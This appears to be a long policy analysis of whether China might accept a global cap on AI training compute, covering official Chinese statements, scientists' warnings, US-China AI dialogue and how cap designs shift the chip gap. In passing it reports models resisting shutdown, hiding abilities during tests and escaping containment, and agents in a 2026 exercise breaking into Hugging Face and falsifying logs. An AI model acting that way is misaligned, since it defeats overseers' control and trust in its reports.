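China repeated its objection to exclusive groups in November 2026, after the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect AI supply chains and work together against theft and smuggling of the technology. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, and VOA reports that the State Department had earlier denied that the initiative was meant to isolate any country. Asked about the declaration the day after the signing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI belonged to everyone and that countries should not split over it by ideology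 or form "exclusive groupings", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026).

Mao's answer is close to the wording of the 2023 Initiative, but the Initiative opposes exclusive groups formed "to obstruct other countries from developing AI", while Mao did not mention a purpose. Taken literally, her objection covers any exclusive group, including a two-member council of China and the United States. But a few missing words at a press conference are probably not strong evidence of a broader objection. Her answer was also mild: she did not threaten retaliation or criticise the United States by name, and she added that the two sides were in communication about their presidents' meeting, due three days later.

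The call to build more data centres is largely compatible with a limit on the size of training runs, since most of the new computing power could be used to run existing models. It conflicts more with a limit on chips. Under the MIRI agreement, nearly every data centre that China helped to build in Africa or Asia would have to admit inspectors.

China's support for open source also conflicts with the published plans, though they discuss this conflict less. The Initiative calls for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available, and Xi repeated his support for open source in 2026. The MIRI agreement's restrictions on research would keep some knowledge out of circulation, and nobody could enforce its limit on further training for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China doubts that China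 is ready to give up open source yet, because the popularity of its free models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, but she expects stricter domestic rules on what companies may release.

Sovereignty has a smaller part in these texts than one might expect, given that it seems the most likely objection to foreign inspectors. The Initiative mainly applies it to companies that supply AI abroad, which should obey local law, and to governments that might use AI to interfere in other countries. The Action Plan mentions respect for sovereignty as a general principle. Neither discusses inspections. China could invoke sovereignty to refuse them, but it could also say, as states normally do when they sign treaties, that consenting to inspections is an exercise of sovereignty.

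The published plans fare very differently against these clauses:

| Chinese principle | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It draft | Scher and colleagues | Amodei, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The UN as main channel | Suspected violations go to the Security Council | A new agency with a council modelled on the UN's | A council of two outside the UN | A coalition of democracies |
| Decisions by consensus | China can veto Security Council action | Majority vote on most matters | Consensus, but only between Washington and Beijing | The coalition decides |
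| Equal rules | One ceiling for all members | One ceiling, but five permanent council seats | One ceiling, but two states run the regime | Partners get benefits that adversaries do not |
| No exclusive groups or coercive measures | No penalty for staying out | Non-members may not hold AI chips | Outsiders lose chip supplies and may face sanctions | Adversaries get fewer chips |

Miotti's draft best matches what China says it wants, and it has the weakest enforcement. The agreement by Scher and colleagues would give China the most power but require it to set aside much of what it has told developing countries since 2023.

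### Room for a cap, or a case against one?

On a hopeful reading, China objects to limits that others impose on it but has left itself free to accept one agreed between equals. Its complaints concern export controls, monopolies and American-led groups. China has not claimed a right to build AI that humans cannot control in any official text, and in several it calls for AI to stay under human control. A ceiling that also applied to American companies, with Chinese inspectors in California, would directly address its complaint about double standards. Beijing has also shown with WAICO that it is prepared to write its AI diplomacy into a treaty. Graylin and colleagues report that the people they met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Inspections and vetoes could ease such doubts, though they would not overcome an objection to limits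 as such.

The sceptical reading rests on what China has built since 2023. The UN resolution, the Action Plan, the cooperation plan of July 2026 and WAICO all provide for spreading AI more widely, and none includes a mechanism for stopping a developer. The request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts was for Washington to remove firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Another was for access to TSMC's factories. Both would help Chinese firms get more or better chips. Graylin also thinks that proposals based on loss of control are unlikely to win support in Beijing, and that joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI has better prospects. These private conversations carry less authority than the official texts, but they are consistent with the texts on computing power.

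China's proposals do not mention a cap, but this does little to show which reading is correct. Diplomats write such texts to attract as many countries as possible, and a government rarely volunteers a position on a proposal that no other government has made. Phrases such as "equal rules" and "human control" would let China accept or refuse a cap without contradicting itself.

The texts are more useful for judging what kind of offer China could publicly defend. A ceiling that an American-led group drew up and enforced by withholding chips would contradict nearly everything China has said on the subject since 2023. It would be much easier to reconcile those statements with a UN-backed ceiling that bound the United States equally and left countries free to use computing power for ordinary purposes. China could defend such a ceiling in public but may not want one. An official proposal to restrain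 Chinese developers as well as foreign ones would be better evidence that it does, and the closest so far is the 2024 recommendation to register powerful systems.

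## Do Chinese leaders and experts fear superintelligence?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have publicly warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Xi and other officials have begun to mention loss of control, but they talk much more about AI as a source of growth, and no senior leader is known to have proposed a halt. The plans that depend on shared fear therefore have allies in China, but these allies only advise the people who make the decisions.

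### What officials have said

Before Xi used strong language about AI, other Chinese officials had done so in speeches to foreigners. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

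Leaders' statements to their own officials are probably better evidence. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage that also covered pandemics and cybersecurity. The Economist saw this as Xi's clearest signal so far that he took warnings of catastrophe seriously. But *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed the monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi called for again in Shanghai in 2026.

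Xi had already raised loss of control in January 2026, at a Politburo session on future technologies. In Shanghai he also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks of AI. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, thinks this might mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves, though she doubts that Chinese leaders share the fears of the international AI safety community. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI and now gets a prominent place. Lu thinks leaders gave it less attention before because the danger seemed distant while Chinese models lagged. If so, the concern that the MIRI plan needs should grow as Chinese labs approach the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere or a bid for influence abroad.

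The most specific official warning is in the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the framework describes a trend towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and warns that the technology might escape human control. It also mentions industry reports of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities during tests and breaking out of containment. These concerns are very close to MIRI's own, but the passage concludes only that the problem "demands attention and vigilance".

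Economic growth influences policy more. In Shanghai, Xi put growth first among his four points and safety second, and he compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability. His government's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI throughout the economy. Graylin and colleagues report that the Party assesses regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, which gives them little reason to hold back a local AI company. Under a cap, Chinese leaders could continue AI Plus with existing models, but they would have to accept that future models were dangerous enough to give up while telling the country to adopt current ones as fast as possible.

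### The scientists who warn of extinction

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he described advanced AI as a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In April 2026, Zeng told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

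Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, he called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk, ahead of misuse and the effects on society (translated in Pekingnology, 2026). He also said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not answer directly, but said that the stage at which AI could improve itself without human engineers "must be avoided". An adviser can evidently discuss a pause in the Party's main newspaper, at least when he also praises Xi's foresight, as Xue did.

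Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint statements warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, either by escaping control or through malicious use. In the first, from Oxford in October 2023, they called coordinated global action critical to preventing "unacceptable risks to humanity". Singer and colleagues counted three statements by mid-2025, of which Xue had signed two. The statements do not commit either government to anything, but they show that prominent scientists from both sides can agree on a description of the danger, which a treaty would need.

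Chinese experts who accept the danger disagree about the remedy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes the views of three others:

- Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, as Zeng did. In 2025 he argued for accelerating defences instead of slowing AI down, because one should answer a sharp spear by building stronger shields.
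- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate.
- Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, thinks that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should be restricted. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products.

Only Zhang's position clearly points towards a lasting limit on what developers may build. Zhou's position would allow any level of capability as long as safety kept pace. Even the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was for six months, whereas the MIRI agreement might last for decades.

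Other scientists worry about hype instead. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people exaggerate isolated successes of AI, and that Song-Chun Zhu, who runs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), calls the field chaotic beneath the excitement. Officials who listen to them may conclude that AI is overhyped and that a global limit would solve an imaginary problem.

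### China's AI safety body

The scientists who fear extinction gained an official-looking platform in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at the Paris AI summit. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents, Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it was a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and research groups under the industry ministry.

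The British institute began with £50 million a year and later had over 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website existed only in English. Several of its members test models, but the association itself did not. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

A document from its launch event also differs between languages. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters because a compute cap is a threshold, though it may be just a loose translation. Both versions call for the world to have the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which goes further than most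 official Chinese texts.

Singer and colleagues believe that CnAISDA's founders are genuinely worried, but that the government backed them mainly to get a place in international discussions. They describe the group as a minority in a policy world focused on development. The network has since grown. In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo says the Shanghai AI Laboratory now has sophisticated tools for testing frontier models. However, he found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, and it also develops its own models.

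### Is superintelligence on Beijing's agenda?

A government has no reason to fear superintelligence unless it expects someone to build it. American observers disagree about whether China's leaders aim for AGI, which usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work. Johnson (2025) argues that AGI is a top priority for the Party, alongside spreading AI through the economy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues instead that Beijing puts long-term development first. After Chinese labs released two strong models in 2026, another article in The Wire China said it was a misconception that Beijing's interest in applications meant it was not pursuing frontier AI.

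Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The five-year plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, uses the term in a call to "explore pathways" to AGI. This is a modest goal, listed alongside several other technologies and industrial applications. Graylin found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one of several long-term aims.

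Researchers seem sceptical too. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A professor from China said that the country's AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The paper describes its international data as limited. Several European participants were just as sceptical, so Silicon Valley's belief in an intelligence explosion may be more unusual than Chinese researchers' doubt.

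Neither view of Beijing's aims helps the MIRI plan much. If Chinese leaders see AI as ordinary industrial technology, they would expect to lose little from a ban on superintelligence but would see no reason to admit inspectors for it. If they are seriously pursuing AGI, they understand what is at stake but have more to give up.

### Reading signals from a one-party state

In April 2026 MIRI collected encouraging statements by Chinese officials and scientists in a memo, which it has updated twice. The memo argues that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance. The quotations support this, but willingness to engage is a much weaker commitment than willingness to stop. MIRI also chose quotations that favour its own proposal and left out most of what the same leaders say about growth. The July edition described Xi's words about loss of control as a warning that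 AI "could escape human control". That was a reasonable inference but more than he said, and the October edition quotes him without that description.

Logogram considers it unlikely that Chinese experts warn about superintelligence to reassure foreigners, because many of the warnings come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences and were not promoted abroad. Experts avoid contradicting the Party, but they have considerable freedom on subjects where it has not settled its position. On this account, their warnings are probably sincere, and they also show that the leadership has not ruled the subject out. Some experts may be speaking partly to appear farsighted, particularly those who have done little work on safety.

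The experts may be sincere, but that doesn't show that anyone in power listens to them. Xue advises the cabinet and Yao has Xi's esteem, but both advise on many things, and Xi's letter praising Yao's scientific work doesn't endorse his politics. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He also found that most leading Chinese labs treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo attended the same conference and called Xi's reference to AI safety groundbreaking. They may both be right, since Triolo was mostly describing institutes that study safety, while Graylin was describing the labs and regulators that a compute cap would depend on.

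Chinese leaders' statements are also hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps which words occur together in American, European and Chinese policy texts. *Anquan* is the central term in the Chinese texts, and the paper concludes that it works as a synonym for keeping social order. This method can show what officials usually mean by a word but not what Xi privately fears, and a rare new concern would barely show up in the results. Xi's use of *shikong*, "loss of control", is therefore more informative than another reference to *anquan* would have been.

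Actions that required China to sacrifice something would be better evidence than any of these statements. Seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed domestic safety commitments, which is weak evidence of this kind. It would be much stronger evidence if Beijing stopped a Chinese lab from training or releasing a model because of the risk of losing control of it.

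### What surveys show

The most relevant survey covers students, not leaders. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. These two universities produce much of China's elite. The researchers recruited participants through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
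|---|---|---|---|
| The world should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |

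When the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk came second, after surveillance. A separate survey by a Beijing research centre that Zeng runs found that 27% of Chinese respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems stronger than GPT-4. In American polls from 2023, between 51% and 61% supported a pause.

The plans assume that people who understand AI better will fear it more. The survey is weak evidence against this. Tsinghua students reported more familiarity with AI than Peking University students but were less likely to expect it to surpass humans. But students who are familiar with today's AI may not know the arguments about superintelligence, and the survey predates both DeepSeek-R1 and the incidents of 2026.

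Corvino and Li warn that students may have given the answers they thought the state wanted, especially as they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. This concern applies most to the figures for regulation and cooperation, which match official policy. The answers about a pause are probably more honest, because the government had no known position on one.

### Which fear would support which limit?

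Only fear of losing control would give China a reason to obey a ceiling when nobody was watching, because a Chinese superintelligence would be as dangerous to China as an American one. But this fear might lead to a different rule from the one MIRI wants. Xue is particularly concerned about AI that improves itself without people, and a government that shared this concern might ban fully automated AI research instead of large training runs. Inspectors would then have to check what a lab's systems were doing, which they couldn't learn by counting chips.

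Fear of social instability is mostly a reason to regulate how companies use AI within China. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have petitioned the government to slow the spread of driverless taxis, but a ceiling on training would not help them, because the models that replace them may already exist. *Technological trade-offs* reports that the share of people who worry that AI might replace their jobs rose from 49% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In a University College London survey, however, under 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, according to SCMP (2026). The surveys asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

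The Party's concern for its own power could still become a fear of superintelligence, because the Party would not control an AI that no human controls. Arcesati mentions an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, that seemed to define human control broadly to include preserving human judgement and power. Foreign advocates of a cap might get further with this argument than with warnings about extinction, though it would appeal equally to a leader who only wanted more political control over Chinese labs.

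Fear of American dominance could lead China to support a limit on computing power or to oppose one. Xue acknowledged in his interview that China fears falling behind, and the Associated Press report on Xi's speech, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), put his complaint about American technology curbs in its headline. A government with this fear could welcome a limit that stopped the American labs, particularly if it expected to lose the race. It would resist one that preserved the American advantage in chips. It would also have a reason to cheat if it suspected that Washington was cheating, and it might lose interest in the limit if China took the lead.

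## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

The two governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. None of their announced agreements restricts chips or training runs. The agreements are still useful evidence for judging the plans because both governments accepted them, whereas a speech shows only what one government is willing to say.

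### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to China's State Council, the two sides discussed risks and governance, and the Chinese delegation argued that the UN should be the main channel for global rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage security risks. Beijing seemed to see them more as a way to steady the overall relationship, as climate talks had once done. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the talks stalled partly because of who was in the delegations, and recommends sending senior officials and technical experts together.

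In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and the statement doesn't cover other weapons or how either country develops AI.

The next step came 18 months later, when Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls it the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. A Chinese spokesman said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

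During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments named their AI dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their accounts differ slightly on the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

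The White House also claimed that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The American name therefore doesn't mean the governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in MIRI's sense. The two governments describe the purpose of the dialogue and the channel in almost identical terms.

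Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China for Trump, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that the two leaders issued a joint declaration on nuclear war with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, the same day, so they had an opportunity to put the AI agreement in writing.

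Without a text, it is hard to tell how much the understanding covers. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions". Either would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but a human would still be "involved" if an officer approved whatever a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

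### Does the incident channel work yet?

The channel does not appear to be open yet. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and neither government appears to have announced its opening since. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The Korea Times took this to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, but Bessent had promised a more technical exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

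*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted after the September summit that nobody had said which incidents would trigger a warning. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo would expect a warning when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

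In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Triolo's rule would have required a warning to Beijing, while Chan's might not have. Without a warning, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

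Triolo also thinks that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff. None of this looks especially difficult, but it will probably take longer than the two months between the summits.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting. As of late November, neither government appears to have announced any plans for AI there.

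### How far is this from a compute regime?

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path from the first declarations to a full agreement. They present it as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and give no dates, but it is a convenient way to judge how far Washington and Beijing are from a full agreement.

| Stage | Main steps | Counterpart by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First declarations | Leaders jointly rule out some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; governments start sharing information, tracking chips, making limited declarations about them and researching verification | Partial: the 2024 nuclear statement, the unwritten Shenzhen understanding and the AI dialogue |
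| 2. Transparency | Secure channels between senior officials; yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems and on data centres; advance notice of large training runs | Partial: the incident channel, agreed but apparently not open |
| 3. Negotiating limits | Talks on a training ban, monitored chips and research restrictions; trials of ways to check how chips are used | None |
| 4. Agreement | The limits take effect | None |
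| 5. Using the time | Research on making superintelligence safe and on managing its effects on society | None |
| 6. Superintelligence | Development with the safeguards found in stage 5 | None |

The two governments have agreed to nothing that corresponds to stages 3 to 6. They have also not agreed to any of the steps in the first two stages that involve computing power, such as declaring their chips to each other, disclosing where their data centres are or giving notice of large training runs. Nor have they made any promise on cyberattacks. Xinhua's list of September results does include a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it would serve one purpose of stage 2, which is to keep either side from mistaking an accident or a rapid advance for an attack.

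The incident channel is also a smaller concession than the other steps in stage 2. A government would use it when something had gone wrong, often something the other side would probably notice anyway. Yearly reports and advance notices would cover systems that work as intended, which both governments consider their most valuable secrets.

Even if Washington and Beijing completed stage 2, developers in both countries could still train models of any size, because the cap would take effect only in stage 4.

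### What would Washington accept?

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as CNA noted in September. According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He could find a deal between two governments easier to accept than the UN rules China prefers, because it might not count as globalist. But a compute cap would clearly control the technology, which he also opposes.

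Trump sounded more willing to regulate AI after Shenzhen. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The next day, at the White House, he also announced "joint guardrails". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports him saying that both leaders wanted regulations. It is unclear what these rules would contain, and the claim about what Xi wants comes from Trump.

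Trump's condition was that he would not accept regulation "if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Common standards for testing models would probably meet that condition. The MIRI agreement probably would not, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect it to impose costs on industry and financial markets, and investors have paid for data centres expecting better models.

Bessent treats safety and competition as separate issues. He told CNBC that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with the AI race, in which "we must stay ahead". He also described Chinese models as dangerous and said the best defence was for American labs to stay at the frontier. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve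 humans, Bessent says*. An incident channel is compatible with this approach because neither side has to slow down to use it, but a compute cap would conflict with it by stopping American labs from advancing as well as Chinese ones.

### Could small steps lead to a treaty?

The Cold War offers some support for starting small, because each later agreement could use methods that both sides had already tried. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they limited missile defences and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of checking compliance from a distance. Scher and colleagues borrow this promise for their draft and find similar language in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the New START treaty of 2010. The 1987 treaty also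 added on-site inspections.

But those inspections came 24 years after the hotline, and the combined arsenals grew for most of that time. A compute cap that took as long could easily arrive after someone had built what it was meant to prevent.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use a more recent precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in talking. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The talks have not led to a limit on either navy in 28 years.

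Many people who recommend small steps on AI do not intend them to lead to a cap on computing power, and the steps they propose would not require one. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices instead of an arms-control deal, and would not negotiate over export controls. AI Safety in China quotes a Chinese expert who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers narrow measures such as incident channels and joint exercises. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, would begin with misuse of AI by non-state actors.

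The best argument for small steps is probably that they would help governments prepare to administer a compute cap. If Triolo is right about what the incident channel requires, each government would have to employ people who understand AI incident reports and make its AI companies submit them, and a
 compute cap would need the same kind of staff and reporting rules. Officials would also learn how the other side responds to bad news, which is hard to find out any other way.

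Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. According to VOA's account, he thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. McGuire still sees value in dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

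The Shenzhen understanding went further than the September results, which counts slightly against McGuire's view. But it is unwritten and appears to restrain neither country's AI developers, so it is a weak test of his claim. A better test would be whether the two governments make even limited declarations about their AI chips, a step in stage 1 of the MIRI path. McGuire was also describing the current relationship, which could change. The Cuban missile crisis made Washington and Moscow more willing to cooperate, and a serious AI accident might do the same for Washington and Beijing, although each might also blame the other.

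## Would a cap fix China in second place?

A cap could leave China behind the United States even if both countries obeyed the same rule. Whether that is a good reason for Beijing to refuse depends on what the rule limits and on whether China would fall further behind without it.

### What the leader would keep

If both countries stopped all training above the same size tomorrow, the leading country would keep the models it has already trained. Chinese models mostly trail by four to eight months, so a halt could turn a temporary lag into a lasting one. The leader's engineers would also still know how they built those models, even if a treaty forbade them to publish or extend that knowledge.

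The leader also has more chips for inference. A country with ten times as many chips can serve ten times as many users, or use ten times as much computation on each answer, which often makes the answer better. Two countries with equally good models could therefore get very different results from them. If the deal collapses, the country with more chips can also train the next generation of models sooner.

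This head start could survive even a long period of cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a three-year pause in AI development by a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. In one case, the follower secretly keeps developing while the leader waits. It overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule and, less than four months later, is the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Without a leader to copy, the follower advances at only 13% of the leader's speed. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate China's abilities.

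Beijing also has grounds to suspect that a cap is meant to keep China behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, with China gradually becoming the main target. In May 2026 Anthropic urged policymakers to tighten those controls and "lock in" a commanding lead for democracies by 2028. Four months later, Amodei called for a slower pace. A Chinese official could easily see the proposed slowdown as a way to secure that lead.

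### How the design of the cap changes the gap

A simplified example shows how much depends on the rule. Country A holds 10 million H100-equivalents and country B holds 1 million, a ratio within the range of estimates for the United States and China. The deal collapses, and each country starts a training run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 29 million chip-days. If each country could use all its chips in parallel with no further loss of efficiency, A would finish in about 3 days and B in about 29.

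| Design | A's chips | B's chips | Ratio | A's time | B's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling per run; both stocks double | 20 million | 2 million | 10 to 1 | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| Equal ceiling per run; only A's stock doubles | 20 million | 1 million | 20 to 1 | 1.4 days | 29 days |
| Freeze on stocks | 10 million | 1 million | 10 to 1 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Both cut by 90% | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 to 1 | 29 days | 290 days |
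| Equal totals at B's level | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 | 29 days | 29 days |
| Equal totals at A's level | 10 million | 10 million | 1 to 1 | 2.9 days | 2.9 days |

The MIRI agreement is closest to the first two rows. A country can keep adding monitored chips, so the ratio could grow even if everyone complied. Freezing chip stocks would prevent that, but it would also stop B from closing the gap.

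Proportional cuts leave the ratio unchanged and stretch A's head start from 26 days to 260, even though they sound fair. But they also slow a breakout, which gives other countries more time to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues considered the extreme version, in which members would decommission existing chips and the factories that make them, and a breakout might take a decade or more. They chose a milder plan so that people could keep using today's models, and they rely on inspections and political will to stop anyone who breaks out.

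Only a cap that gives both sides equal totals removes the gap in chips. But A would have to give up nine-tenths of its stock, or B would have to acquire nine million more H100-equivalents, worth about $300 billion at the H100's release price.

The times would be longer in practice, partly because developers run many experiments before a large training run. The 26-day head start is short compared with the existing lag in models, but in the 29 days that B needs for its first run, A could complete ten such runs, or a single run ten times as large.

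### Why the leader's promises are hard to believe

A could promise not to exploit its advantage, but B would need a reason to believe the promise. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational states can almost always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He gave two reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. States hide their strength and resolve from each other, and they face a commitment problem, in which both sides would be better off with a deal but each knows that the other will have an incentive to break it.

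Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help as they would between two traders, because a gunslinger who is cheated once may not survive to respond.

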